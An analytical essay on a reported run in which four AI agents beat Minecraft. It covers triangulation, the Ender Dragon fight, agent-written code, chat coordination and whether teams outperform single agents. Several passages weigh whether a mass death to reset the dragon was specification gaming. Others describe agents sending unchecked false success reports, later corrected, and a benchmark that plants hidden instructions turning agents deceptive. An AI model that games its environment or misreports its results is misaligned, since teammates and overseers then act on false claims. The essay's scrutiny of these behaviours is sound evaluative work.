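In *How to do triangulation*, a discussion on the speedrunning site speedrun.com, a player describes a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. The character throws an eye, turns 90 degrees, runs 50 or 100 blocks and throws again. The player then divides 45 by the difference between the two angles and multiplies by the distance run. The estimate is exact when the difference is 45 degrees, but about a fifth too short for a distant stronghold. With a run of 100 blocks, this method would have put janesick's stronghold about 1,000 blocks away instead of 1,280.

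Speedrunners now use software for the arithmetic. *Ninjabrain-Bot* (Ninjabrain1, 2021) is a calculator that speedrun.com has allowed in record attempts since December 2021. The player looks at the eye in flight and presses two keys to copy the character's position and viewing angle. The calculator then works out the stronghold's location, taking into account how the game places strongholds and how accurately the player usually measures.

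Ninjabrain1 puts the typical human error at 0.05 to 0.2 degrees with a wide field of view, and at 0.005 to 0.01 degrees for players who zoom in and correct the reading by fractions of a pixel. janesick's first line was more accurate than either. This was due more to the interface than to skill, because janesick didn't have to line up a crosshair with a small moving object.

The method is so common that some players find it dull. *Shifting Strongholds*, a suggestion on Minecraft's official feedback site, argues that finding the stronghold is "not a gameplay challenge; it's a math problem" and proposes that eyes point only to a general area.

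The method was almost certainly in Argon's training data, so janesick's achievement was applying it rather than inventing it. The agent identified the method as suitable for the situation and reused the first measurement in a second program. It also wrote code to track a moving eye through Mineflayer, which guides for human players don't cover.

Copying the formula in PixelRayn's paper would not have been enough. It describes each line by its slope, which becomes infinite when an eye flies exactly north or south, and in one place it divides by the sum of the two slopes instead of their difference. janesick's version uses directions instead of slopes and has neither problem.

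janesick did take a risk by throwing only twice. Two lines almost always cross somewhere, even if one of the measurements is bad. Ninjabrain1 warns that players often spoil a reading by moving slightly during the throw, and janesick's program would then have returned a wrong location without any error message.

*The cocked hat* (Bárány, Steiger and Toledo, 2020) explains that ships' navigators guarded against this by plotting a third line. The three lines usually form a small triangle, called a "cocked hat", and a large triangle is a sign that something has gone wrong. To plot a third line, janesick would have had to accept a 20 per cent chance of losing an eye. The agent could have checked the crossing against the corner of the chunk without risking an eye, since a bad measurement would probably have put the crossing somewhere else, but the printed code doesn't do this.

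### Twelve eyes in the water

A character can walk 1.3 kilometres in about five minutes, but two and a half hours passed between janesick's calculation and the opening of the portal. The team spent some of that time travelling and searching underground, and at one point nearly lost all the eyes.

auratian was carrying all twelve when it drowned. A character under water has about 15 seconds of air and, from full health, dies about ten seconds after that runs out. The median program in the run lasted 33.5 seconds, so a character could drown before its agent had read any output showing that it was in trouble.

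Losing the twelve eyes would have been worse than losing the blaze powder when janesick died, because each eye also contained a pearl. With only its three spare pearls left, the team would have needed nine more, as well as at least six blaze rods.

A single carrier is more likely than four to deliver the full set of eyes, because the portal needs all twelve and the death of any one of four carriers could cause a delay. If each carrier had, for illustration, a one in five chance of losing its load, one carrier would deliver all twelve 80 per cent of the time, and four would do so only 41 per cent of the time. Dividing the eyes among the four players would have limited the loss from one death to three eyes, which the team could have replaced using its three spare pearls and two blaze rods.

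The safest arrangement is probably for one player to carry the eyes with a teammate close by. Whether or not the players had planned it, bulicame was 8 metres away when auratian drowned carrying the eyes. The eyes also fell into water rather than lava.

auratian could still help after its death, since only its character had died and the agent kept its knowledge of what had happened. Both auratian and janesick sent bulicame the exact position of the eyes and the minute at which they would vanish. bulicame picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

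bulicame had therefore used up half of the five minutes, although the eyes were only a few seconds away. It probably spent most of that time finishing one program, reading the messages in its output and writing another to fetch the eyes. auratian might not have made it back in time on its own. If it had come back to life in the village and the eyes were near the stronghold, it would have needed almost four minutes at a sprint, before allowing for any time to think.

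Without the deadline in the messages, bulicame could not have known how long it could safely continue its current task. The coordinates were just as important, because a program can walk straight to them, while "near where I drowned" would have required a search.

At 13 hours and 17 minutes, bulicame reported that the portal was lit, with all twelve eyes in place. Faldor and colleagues give the same time for reaching the stronghold, probably because they counted it as reached when the portal opened rather than when the first player entered.

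## Fourteen hours against the Ender Dragon

The first player stepped through the portal 16 minutes after bulicame reported it lit. Faldor and colleagues report that the dragon killed the team's characters 69 times over the next 13 hours and 41 minutes, or about once every twelve minutes. The count may leave out some deaths that the dragon caused indirectly, such as by knocking a character into the void.

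### How the fight works

Characters arrive in the End on an obsidian platform five blocks square. In this run the platform was separate from the main island, so the players had to build a bridge to the island and a staircase up its cliff. The platform has no cover, and the dragon can knock a character off the edge into the void, which kills the character and destroys everything it is carrying.

The dragon spends most of its time circling the pillars, where a sword can't reach it. Now and then it perches, which means that it lands on the unlit exit portal in the middle of the island. Minecraft Bedrock Wiki gives the odds. Each time the dragon reaches the end of a flight path, its chance of landing is

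1 / (3 + number of crystals still standing)

With all ten crystals standing, the chance is 1 in 13. With none, it is 1 in 3.

Just over a second after the dragon perches, it roars and breathes a harmful cloud at any character within 20 blocks, and armour doesn't block the damage. It takes off after four breaths, or sooner if it loses more than 50 health points while perched. It has 200 health points, so a team that attacks only while it is perched needs about four perches to kill it, doing about 50 points of damage in each. A blow to the head does full damage, but a blow of d points anywhere else does only d/4 + 1 (if d is at least 1). A sword blow worth 6 points does 2.5 to the body, so killing the dragon would take 34 such blows to the head or 80 to the body.

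That is without the healing from the crystals, which also make perches rarer and so give the dragon more time to recover between them.

### Rules written between attempts

Between attempts, the agents inspected the dragon's internal state and wrote rules for the next try. One rule was never to wait on the arrival platform. This would help any player, but it was especially important for the agents because their characters stood still between programs.

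Another rule was to approach the dragon only while it perched. Minecraft numbers the dragon's behaviours from 0 to 10, including 0 for circling, 5 to 7 for having landed, and 8 for charging at a character. A program can read this number and hold the character back until the dragon has landed. This would have suited agents that couldn't revise their decisions while a program was running, although Faldor and colleagues don't describe how the players coded the rule.

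The rule made attacks safer, but the agents could hardly win the fight by following it while the crystals stood. The dragon would land after one flight path in 13 on average, take off again after losing about a quarter of its health, and have plenty of time to recover before its next landing.

### Emptying the End

The dragon also sometimes got stuck. Faldor and colleagues don't give the cause, but the game has known faults that could explain it. Mojang's *Ender Dragon dragon phase behaviors are broken after 19w08b*, a confirmed bug report, describes a dragon that gets stuck flying back and forth. A second report, Mojang's *Ender Dragon incorrect vertical velocity causes erratic behavior*, describes an error in the dragon's vertical speed that makes it fly around its target without settling there, most obviously when it tries to perch.

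Both reports list only versions newer than the one DeepMind used. But they trace the fault to 19w08b, a test version from early 2019, so DeepMind's version probably had it too. If this was the cause, it would have hurt this team badly, because the team's own rule was to wait for an opening that never comes if the dragon can't land.

A third report, Mojira's *MC 304070*, fits less well. It describes a dragon that stops acting after it perches on a placed block, but the player who reported the bug could not reproduce it in survival mode.

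The team's remedy was to leave the End so that the dragon would reset. Minecraft stops running parts of the world with no players nearby and reloads them when someone returns. According to the Minecraft Bedrock Wiki, the area around the exit portal stays loaded as long as one player is within 192 blocks of a point above it. The reset would therefore have failed if even one of the four agents had stayed to fight.

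To reset the dragon, all four players had to be out of the End at the same time. A character can leave the End while the dragon is alive only by dying, so about seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four jumped into the void within six minutes. They respawned in the Overworld without the items they had been carrying. The first to jump had to stay out until the last had gone. A single agent could have reset the dragon by killing its own character, without having to coordinate with others.

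The reset gave them a working dragon, but all ten crystals were still standing.

### Dirt and bare hands

About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the crystals kept healing the dragon to full health. It also worked out how to reach them without a pickaxe. A character could climb beside a pillar by stacking dirt under its feet, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand.

Dirt was a sensible choice for players who kept losing their equipment, because they could gather it without tools. The dragon destroys most blocks it touches, including dirt, but cobblestone would have been no better. End stone, the pale rock of the island, survives the dragon but is slow to mine.

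Guides advise against nearly every part of this plan. Minecraft Wiki recommends a bow for most of the crystals and calls climbing the towers extremely dangerous, because the dragon can easily knock a climber off. The crystals also explode when hit, so the guide suggests striking a caged one at close range only in strong armour.

That is good advice for a player who wants to survive with their equipment, but this team was already dying to the dragon every twelve minutes. A destroyed crystal stays destroyed even if the blast kills the character that hit it, so the plan would have been worthwhile even at one death per crystal. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many deaths each crystal took, or explain how the players got past the iron bars that, according to *End Crystal*, surround two of the ten.

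The team destroyed all ten crystals in 4 hours and 40 minutes, and gyldenia accounted for six of them. The last fell at 26 hours 34 minutes. If the 4 hours and 40 minutes run from the first crystal to the last, the first fell shortly before the 22-hour mark, most of an hour after auratian had the idea. The team then destroyed one about every half hour.

The dragon died 39 minutes after the team destroyed the last crystal. It could no longer heal, so the damage from each perch carried over to the next, and it was landing far more often. bulicame struck the final blow with 2.5 of its 20 health points left, less than half of what a direct hit from the dragon takes from an unarmoured character on Easy. If bulicame had died first, the team would probably have lost only some time, because its teammates could have kept attacking the wounded dragon.

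### Why the crystals took so long

Stacked dirt solved the climb, although Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* credits it with solving the End. The team had spent about seven and a half hours in the End before anyone proposed climbing. If it had gone for the crystals on arrival and then worked at the same pace, it would have killed the dragon before the twentieth hour. This estimate probably overstates the loss a little, because the bridge, staircase and rules from those hours made the later attempts easier.

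Argon's knowledge of Minecraft makes the delay puzzling. Faldor and colleagues offer no explanation, so what follows is inference.

One possible cause is the interface. A person at a screen sees a white beam running from the crystal to the dragon whenever it heals. The agents could read the dragon's hidden state, including its health, but they saw no images, and a program that checks health only occasionally can miss the healing. If it finds the dragon at its full 200 points after an attack, the blows may have missed, or they may have landed and a crystal restored the lost health. To tell the two apart, an agent would have to record the dragon's health repeatedly during and after the attack.

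The deaths may also have drawn attention away from the crystals. Deaths and a stuck dragon are both hard to miss, and the three rules that Faldor and colleagues report deal with those two problems. None of them is about making damage last. The notes may even have made this worse, because an agent that reread the rules after compacting its context would have found a list of ways to survive and could easily have taken survival for the main difficulty.

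Or the agents may have known about the crystals but assumed they couldn't reach them. Faldor and colleagues describe the discovery that no pickaxe was needed as part of the breakthrough, which suggests that the lack of one had seemed to be an obstacle. The advice on Minecraft Wiki is to bring a bow with two or three stacks of arrows (128 to 192), diamond armour or better, and potions that slow a fall. An agent that recalled this advice would have known only a method that required equipment its team could not gather after dozens of deaths. It needed a worse method that worked with no equipment, and guide writers have little reason to describe one.

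This last explanation suggests that the delay came less from forgetfulness than from trouble adapting standard advice to an unusual situation. It doesn't fit well with Faldor and colleagues' account, which presents the healing itself as something auratian found out. The recorded programs could probably show which is right. If players were already looking up the crystals' positions in the fifteenth hour, they knew that the crystals mattered but lacked a plan. Faldor and colleagues don't report having checked.

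### Whether the tactics were fair

The team read the dragon's hidden state and killed all four characters to reset it, which some readers might consider cheating. DeepMind's instructions can be read either way, because they allowed any means within the rules of survival mode but prohibited exploiting flaws in the environment or the judging.

Neither method interfered with the judging. DeepMind's goal was for the agents to kill the dragon, and they did so by destroying its crystals and hitting it until it had no health left, much as the game's designers intended.

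Using the hidden state is the easier of the two to defend, because DeepMind chose an interface that supplies it. People also use technical views of the game, and Minecraft Wiki strongly advises Java Edition players to turn on a display that outlines where the dragon can take damage. But that display doesn't show which behaviour the dragon is in, and many public servers would ban a person who modified the game to reveal such information. The agents therefore had an advantage over people, which matters for any comparison with human play, but they didn't break their instructions to get it.

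The reset is closer to an exploit. Faldor and colleagues defend the jump into the void by noting that human players use the same shortcut. Minecraft Wiki mentions it as a way home from the End's outer islands, though only for players whose settings let them keep their items when they die. But those players jump to travel, whereas the team jumped to make the server unload a whole dimension, which takes advantage of how the software saves memory. A strict reader could call this exploiting a flaw in the environment.

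The reset was arguably not gaming, because it took no health from the dragon and left every crystal in place. If a bug had stuck the dragon, the reset undid the bug and restored the intended fight, though it took four deaths and the loss of whatever the characters were carrying. Attacking the dragon while it was stuck would have been much more questionable, although human players do something similar on purpose. Minecraft Wiki lists trapping the dragon in flowing water as it tries to perch, then shooting it until it dies, as an alternative strategy.

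The Observer and the researchers who sampled the logs found no specification gaming. This is less helpful than it sounds, because Faldor and colleagues don't mention whether the Observer and the researchers considered the reset and judged it acceptable, or never thought of it as a possible problem.

On balance, the reset looks like a legitimate repair. A reader could still object that death had so little consequence for this team that it could give up four lives for a technical fix and return to the fight soon afterwards. That is really an objection to DeepMind's choice of ordinary survival mode over Hardcore.

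## The 2,783 programs the agents wrote

The agents had run 2,783 programs by the time they won, a number Tom's Hardware put in its headline. Most were short scripts for a single task, and many contained the same code, so the total doesn't mean 2,783 separate applications. An agent that ran a script, changed one line to fix an error and ran it again probably added two to the total.

### Pace and errors

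The four players ran similar numbers of programs: 735 for auratian, 727 for gyldenia, 675 for bulicame and 646 for janesick. That is about 100 an hour for the team, or one every two to two and a half minutes for each player. The counts are a poor measure of who contributed most, since janesick ran the fewest and found both the Nether fortress and the stronghold.

The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The average was about 56 seconds, given that a program was running for about 40 per cent of each player's time. For the average to be that high, the longer half of the programs must have averaged at least 79 seconds, so the players must have regularly raised the time limit above its default of 60 seconds.

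After each program, the agent spent an average of about 85 seconds reading the result, thinking and writing the next one. The four agents made roughly 24,000 model calls (requests to Argon for its next piece of output), or between eight and nine for every program. The extra calls presumably went to tasks such as reading notes, checking Mineflayer's documentation and editing files.

About 22 per cent of the programs, or roughly 610, ended in an error. If they took as long as the others, they used about 24 of the team's 109 hours of combined playing time. Some of that time was still useful, because a program that crashes on its eighth block of iron has already mined seven, and the error message helps the agent find the faulty line.

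Not all of the other 78 per cent succeeded. A program can run to the end without an error and still achieve nothing, for example if the character walks to the right place and finds no iron there.

### How code outlived a program

Each program ran as the body of a JavaScript function, and JavaScript normally discards a function's variables when the function finishes. To keep data for later programs, the agents stored it in the global object, which any code in the same running process can access.

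Counting items is a simple example. Minecraft's inventory is a list of stacks, and a stack of arrows holds at most 64, so 70 arrows take up at least two stacks. A program can define a function that adds up the stacks and store it on the global object under a name such as countItem. Later programs can count arrows, pearls or blaze rods in one line.

Faldor and colleagues found that the players kept 146 pieces of code and state (stored data, such as a number or a set of coordinates) in this way. These included 42 helper functions, such as one for counting items and one for timed walking, which probably abandoned a route after a set time.

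Helper functions saved the agents from solving the same problem again. They were especially useful after an agent compacted its context and lost the details of a fix. The agent could still use the function by looking up its name and what it did in its notes.

The global object exists only in the memory of a running process, so restarting that process would have erased it. The game server restarted six times, but Faldor and colleagues don't say whether the bots' process restarted with it. If it did, the players had to define their helpers again, perhaps from copies in the code workspaces on their own machines.

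The earlier Minecraft agent Voyager also reused small programs, which it stored in a skill library, according to The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*.

### A fix for crafting

Nineteen minutes after the start, when the team had run perhaps thirty programs, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items and explained how to avoid it. Faldor and colleagues don't say what the quirk was.

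A program crafts an item with Mineflayer by looking up the recipe and passing it to the library's crafting function, along with a crafting table if the recipe requires one. Programs can instead call a helper that performs this step and adds a workaround, such as checking that the new item has appeared in the inventory and trying again if it hasn't.

A helper with the fix appears in 655 programs, nearly a quarter of them all, and all four players used it. The number may be this high because the characters died constantly and had to replace their tools, even though a good pickaxe lasts a long time. Some programs may also have contained the helper without using it, if a player pasted the same block of code at the top of every script.

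The fix was easier to apply than the rules players posted in the chat after losing items in the Nether, because an agent only had to remember to call the helper, and the fix was the same every time.

### Staying afloat

Another helper kept characters from drowning while their agents were busy. A Minecraft character sinks in water unless the player holds down the jump key. A program can start a loop that checks several times a second whether the character is in water and holds or releases the key accordingly. The loop runs on the game server, so it can continue without further model calls after the program that started it has finished.

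This mattered because a character drowns in about 25 seconds, and the average gap between programs was much longer. Without the loop, a character left in deep water when its program ended would usually have drowned before the next one began.

The player auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender. Faldor and colleagues don't say when the players wrote the loop, so it may not have existed yet, or auratian may not have started it. It may also have been running and failed, since holding jump doesn't help a character trapped under a rock ceiling.

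### Stopping leftover code

The keep-afloat loop works because JavaScript code can keep running after its program seems to have ended. This caused a fault when the players didn't intend it.

The fault arises when a program reaches its time limit. The client stops waiting and returns control to the agent, but the code keeps running on the server. JavaScript has no command to stop a running function from outside. Shutting down the whole process would stop it, but would also disconnect the character and erase the helpers.

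Suppose a program sends a character west to cut ten logs and runs out of time after six. The agent reads the output, notices that night is falling and writes a second program that sends the character east to a shelter. But the first program hasn't stopped, and it still has four logs to cut. JavaScript runs one piece of code at a time and switches to another whenever the current one has to wait, such as for the character to finish a step. The two programs therefore alternate, the second sending the character east and the first sending it back west, and the character may still be outside when the monsters appear.

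This is a concurrency fault, an error caused by two pieces of code using the same thing at the same time. Such faults are hard to find because each program works correctly when it runs alone. The agent would see only that the character had failed to reach the shelter, and might blame the route or the terrain.

The players solved the problem with a counter. A minimal version needs only three lines at the top of each program:

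```
global.current = (global.current || 0) + 1;
const myNumber = global.current;
const isCancelled = () => global.current !== myNumber;
```

The first line raises a shared number by one, starting from zero if no number exists yet. The second makes a private copy for this program. The third defines a test that is true when the shared number no longer matches the copy.

If the woodcutting program is number 41, its loop runs the test before each log and continues as long as the shared number is 41. When the shelter program starts, it raises the number to 42. The woodcutting loop stops the next time it runs the test, and only the shelter program then controls the character.

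janesick's program for tracking the Eye of Ender contains a test called isCancelled, which its loop runs on every pass. DeepMind supplied no helpers of its own, so this was probably the players' counter at work.

The counter can't interrupt code mid-action. If the leftover program has just started a 200-block walk, it won't check the counter until the walk ends, so a careful programmer divides long actions into short ones. Every new program also has to raise the counter, because otherwise the old code keeps running. The keep-afloat loop must ignore the counter, or the next program would stop the loop.

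The counter appears in 1,519 programs, about 55 per cent of the total. Many of the others may not have needed it, because a program that only reads the inventory finishes almost at once. Such a program could still have left an older one running if it didn't raise the counter.

### Why code suits a long task

Acting through code let the agents do a lot with each model call. Minecraft updates its world 20 times a second, or about 7.8 million times over the four players' combined 109 hours. An agent that chose an action at every update would have needed a model call for each one. The players made roughly one call per 330 updates, and their programs controlled their actions between calls.

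Some tasks moved too fast for the model to do directly. The players made a call about every 16 seconds on average, and a flying eye would have been gone before a model could look at it twice. To track the eye, janesick's triangulation program recorded its position every 50 milliseconds.

Code also repeats a task exactly. If a model chose each of a hundred steps separately and got each one right 99 per cent of the time, it would get all hundred right only 37 per cent of the time. A loop that correctly mines one block will usually mine the next hundred in the same way. The agent has to get the code right only once, and can test it on a short task first.

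The same property spreads mistakes. If a helper contains a wrong assumption, every program that calls it is wrong too, and a mistake in a helper that all four players use can hold up the whole team. The crafting quirk was an example of this in a tool written by people. It affected anyone who used Mineflayer's crafting function until gyldenia found a way around it.

### What code costs

The drawback of acting in long stretches is that the agents make no decisions in between, and only background loops protect a character while its agent thinks. Faldor and colleagues name only a few of the 42 helpers, so the agents may also have had loops for fleeing or fighting. The 605 deaths suggest any such protection was far from complete.

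Longer programs leave a character idle for less of the time. If an agent needs 85 seconds between programs, its character is active about a quarter of the time with 30-second programs and about two thirds of the time with three-minute programs. But the agent then can't change what the character does for three minutes at a time. Long programs therefore make sense for digging a tunnel near home but are risky in the Nether or in front of the dragon, where circumstances change within seconds.

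Background loops avoid part of this trade-off because they react at the speed of the game. They work best when the right response is always the same, as it nearly always is for a character under water. But whether to fight a monster, run from it or hide depends on the character's health and equipment and on the terrain, and an agent would have to write the loop to account for all of these in advance.

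Programs can also report success without checking for it. An agent may write a script that attacks a blaze, walks to where the rod should have dropped and then announces in the chat that it has the rod. Unless the script checks for the rod first, it sends the message even if the blaze dropped nothing. auratian once announced a false success this way and blamed an "unguarded" branch of its script, meaning a part that ran without the necessary check.

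The fix is to count the rods before and after the fight and report success only if the number has gone up. With a helper for counting items, this check takes a line or two. But the agent has to include it every time, and the output of a script without it looks just as successful.

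## How the four agents divided the work and corrected one another

A false report does more damage to a team than to a lone agent, because three other players may act on it. The players passed information through the game's chat, which they used sparingly, and through the shared memory.

### Chat and shared notes

The four players sent 229 messages before the win: 79 from gyldenia, 53 from auratian, 50 from janesick and 47 from bulicame. That averages one message for every twelve programs, and about two messages an hour per player.

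Other agents have talked far more in Minecraft. For its *Agents in Games* (2026), the start-up investor Y Combinator worked with a company called Olam Labs to put fifty agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into a survival world for three hours and tell them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 an hour each. Fifty agents with such a vague goal have more to discuss than four whose shared goal is to kill a dragon, and the fifty could also message each other privately.

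The chat was slow because players saw new messages only in their programs' output. At their average pace, a message that arrived just after one program had finished would go unread for well over two minutes, which was still quick enough for telling a teammate where a chest was.

The players kept longer-lasting information in the shared memory, including quirks of their tools and the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers. Unlike a chat message, a note survives when an agent compacts its context, but it helps only if the agent thinks to look it up. It can also go out of date, for example when someone empties a chest. Faldor and colleagues don't report how many notes the players wrote or how often they read them, so the 229 messages may be only a small part of what the agents told each other.

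### How the roles formed

Nobody coordinated the work for the first ten minutes, and by then the team had stone tools but no iron ones. janesick proposed a division of labour in the chat, and within a minute auratian posted a different plan. gyldenia replied "Copy that!" and the roles settled quickly, without a vote or a leader. Faldor and colleagues don't say whose plan the team followed. Given the delay in the chat, auratian may have written its plan before seeing janesick's.

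Four copies of the same model need to divide the work early because they are likely to choose the same first task. Y Combinator's fifty agents began by cutting down almost every tree within reach of the starting point in 90 seconds. Their leader, Ada, later had to ask them to explore farther away instead of repeating each other's harvesting. If all four agents in DeepMind's run had looked for diamonds, nobody would have been left to find food.

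According to Faldor and colleagues, each agent settled into a role. That description best fits janesick, which made the tools, found the Nether fortress and located the stronghold. The others changed jobs as the game went on; gyldenia, for example, went from gathering food to hunting Endermen to destroying crystals.

The agents mostly divided up the work one task at a time. This suited Minecraft, because a team doesn't need a dedicated diamond miner once it has the diamonds it needs. All four agents ran on Argon, so none was more talented than the others. They differed in where their characters were, what they were carrying and what they had learned so far. An agent that has just found a fortress, for example, is the obvious one to go back there, because it already knows the way.

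### Two false reports

The agents wrote their chat messages into programs before running them. If a program didn't check its result, it could send a message reporting success even though the task had failed, before the agent knew the outcome.

This is a mistake rather than a lie, because a liar believes the statement is false. But teammates can't tell whether an agent wrote a message before or after checking, so the mistake misleads them just as a lie would.

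auratian's false success was a case of this kind. It corrected the claim two minutes later, telling the team that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". Two minutes is roughly the time an agent needed to read one program's output and run another, so auratian probably noticed the error as soon as it saw the result.

The other false report came from janesick, which burned to death carrying twelve portions of blaze powder and announced one second later that it was back with them. This message was almost certainly scripted, though Faldor and colleagues don't say so. One second is far too short for an agent to read about its death, decide what to say and send a new program.

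Respawning could explain why the program didn't catch the problem. If janesick's bed was at the base, the character would have respawned there and passed a check that tested only whether it was home. The program would also have needed to check for the powder.

gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. It could have done so by comparing janesick's message with the server's record of deaths, which DeepMind's instructions told the agents where to find. A team that believed the report might have stopped hunting blazes. janesick would presumably have noticed its empty inventory before long, but until it told the others, they would have been planning around powder that no longer existed.

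Both corrections are encouraging, since agents that pass on each other's errors could waste hours. But these are only two examples, and Faldor and colleagues don't say how many false reports went uncorrected. They could find out by comparing the 229 messages with the server log.

The players also had no reason to mislead each other. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) describes a harder test, a cooking game in which some of the four agents receive hidden instructions that override their cooperative behaviour. gyldenia caught a false report from an honest teammate, and the server log was enough to disprove it. A deceptive teammate could choose claims that are harder to check.

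### How emergent the teamwork was

Faldor and colleagues list five "emergent behaviors" among the players: specialising, keeping a shared memory, building tools, looking out for each other and correcting errors. The term usually means that a group does something nobody built into its members.

DeepMind had asked in general terms for shared notes, reusable tools and honest reports. The agents worked out the details themselves, as with a crafting fix that all four adopted.

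The instructions didn't mention roles, but they told the agents that they were a team of four and could decide how to share the work, which comes close to asking them to divide it. The agents in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* get much more guidance, with a planning phase before the game and instructions to discuss roles, stations and handovers.

The word fits the rescues best, because nothing in the instructions suggested them. But an agent could make a rescue without caring about its teammate. When bulicame picked up the twelve eyes that auratian had dropped, it saved something the whole team needed to win.

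Argon was also trained on a great deal of text about people working together, probably including many accounts of Minecraft players sharing chests and returning each other's belongings. People say "Copy that!" over a radio. Faldor and colleagues describe the habits as familiar from effective human teams, which we would expect if the model had learned them from text about such teams. The habits were unscripted in that DeepMind didn't write them into the task, but there is little reason to think they arose from the agents' interaction.

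Y Combinator's agents are a better example of emergence in that stronger sense. Nobody appointed a leader, but Ada was listed first in the agents' directory of colleagues. The others began asking her for approval, and she wrote the colony's plan. The agents may well have gotten the idea of having a leader from training data, but Ada became the leader because of the order of the list and how the agents responded to it.

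Faldor and colleagues measured the habits by counting the messages that matched simple patterns, and one message could count towards several habits. This method is easy to repeat, but messages don't always reflect what the agents did. A search for words like "careful" would count a warning that came too late to help, and would miss a player who silently picked up a teammate's items. A person could read all 229 messages in an afternoon and check each one against what happened in the game. A fairer count would also include bad habits, such as ignored warnings and duplicated work.

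### Whether the team helped

DeepMind reported only one run, with four players. It reported no comparison run with a single player, or with four players without chat or shared memory. The paper therefore can't show that teamwork made the win faster, cheaper or more likely.

A second player clearly mattered at some points in the run, such as the recovery of the eyes. Having four players also caused problems that a lone agent would not have had. For instance, all four had to leave the End to reset the dragon. For seven and a half hours, none of the four acted on the fact that the crystals were healing the dragon. Four people with different experience might have been less likely to share that oversight than four copies of one model.

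One agent can be enough to kill the dragon. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single agent did so, though it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, propose a way to measure whether a task needs a team:

N = time the most capable single agent would need / time available

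If N is above 1, one agent can't finish in time. N is calculated from the time the work itself takes, leaving out walking and planning, so it may understate the need for a team. DeepMind set no deadline, so N is effectively zero for killing the dragon.

Many earlier tests of Minecraft teams have the same property. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White et al., 2025) introduced the MineCollab benchmark, and Yi and colleagues put N at zero for its building tasks, 1.76 for crafting and 1.87 for cooking. A high score on a task with an N of zero shows that a team can do the work, but a single agent might have done it too.

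### Teams with and without a leader

A team can save time even on a task that one agent could do alone. *S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared a single Minecraft agent with teams in which a leader gave orders and the others carried them out. The table shows how many minutes the single agent and each team took to collect 50 of each material.

| Agents, including the leader | 50 logs | 50 stones | 50 iron |
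|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 6.5 | no progress |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.9 | no progress |
| 3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | no progress |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 15.3 |

Four agents collected the logs in half the time a single agent took, but used twice as much agent time in total. They were slower than a single agent at collecting stone, which lies a few blocks below the surface almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues explain that one agent already collects stone efficiently, while a team has to wait for its slowest member. Iron is hard to find, so more searchers have a better chance of finding it, and the leader could give the whole job to whichever worker found some.

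These numbers are rough. The team of two collected logs three minutes faster than the single agent, even though its leader doesn't mine and it had only one worker. The difference could be due to chance or to the leader's planning, since the leader used GPT-4, a stronger model than the workers' GPT-3.5.

The explanation for iron still applies to DeepMind's run. Four players could look for a fortress, lava and villages in several directions at once, and collect pearls and blaze rods at the same time. The benefit was probably smaller when the team had to carry blaze powder along one dangerous route, because extra players didn't make the route safer. But more carriers could make more attempts in the same time.

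DeepMind's agents had no leader, which may have slowed them down. In another test by Chen and colleagues, a team with a leader mined 50 stones in 7.5 minutes. A team in which any agent could give orders to any other took 9.3 minutes, and a chain of agents that worked one after another took 29.0 minutes.

Yi and colleagues also found that central coordination worked better than letting agents coordinate among themselves. A central planner saved time on messages and model calls, though it still did worse than a conventional program that had full knowledge of the world and followed scheduling rules written by people. Their agents differ in speed, eyesight and tools, and some of their tasks are urgent, such as building a shelter before lava floods in. Losing a few minutes to negotiation matters much more in those tasks than in a 27-hour run.

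### Comparisons at equal cost

Four agents also use more computing than one, and the extra computing might help just as much without teamwork. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined this possibility in nine published studies of language-model teams, most of which involved answering questions rather than acting in a world.

Such studies often compare a team with one answer from one model. A fairer baseline is the same model's most common answer over several attempts. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat the single answer, it had no advantage over this baseline. Against baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored about four percentage points lower on average.

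One of the nine studies shows how the choice of comparison can reverse the result. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that a debate among five agents was more accurate than a single model but less accurate than a simple vote among the agents' answers before they debated. Across 14 combinations of models and question sets, the single model averaged 67.0 per cent correct, the debate 71.5 per cent and the vote 74.7 per cent.

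The vote was also cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would cost as many tokens as a debate:

k = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the fraction of tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads. The first term covers all the agents' turns, and the second covers the tokens they read from one another's answers. If r is one half, for example, a debate with five agents and two rounds uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, compared with five for the vote.

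Discussion can make a group worse because agents sometimes abandon correct answers. In a simplified model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi assumes that each round turns a wrong agent right with probability a and a right agent wrong with probability b, however many of its teammates are right. Talking then lowers the group's accuracy if the accuracy starts above

a / (a + b)

If a round of discussion corrects 30 per cent of the wrong agents and misleads 10 per cent of the right ones, it improves the group's accuracy only when fewer than 75 per cent of the agents start out right. A group that starts at 80 per cent falls to 78. The better the agents are on their own, the fewer there are to correct and the more there are to mislead. Two good corrections in DeepMind's chat are therefore not enough to show whether talking helped overall without knowing how often messages misled a teammate.

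*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require several linked steps. With the same number of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat teams. One reason is that an agent working from another agent's summary can't recover what the summary left out, while a single agent has everything in its context.

Unlike these teams, the Minecraft players could see different parts of the world, so janesick could tell the others where the fortress was and save them the search. Agents answering a question usually all see the same text, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that talking can't add information in that case.

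Having different information isn't always enough, however. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which each agent received only part of the evidence. The agents that debated did better than a group that used less compute and didn't communicate, but worse than random guessing among the four possible answers and worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content. The experiment used an open-weight model, and Argon may be much better at combining evidence.

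Four characters can also work in four places at once, an advantage that agents answering a question don't have. A team might therefore use more tokens than a single agent and still finish hours earlier, so a fair comparison has to report both token use and completion time.

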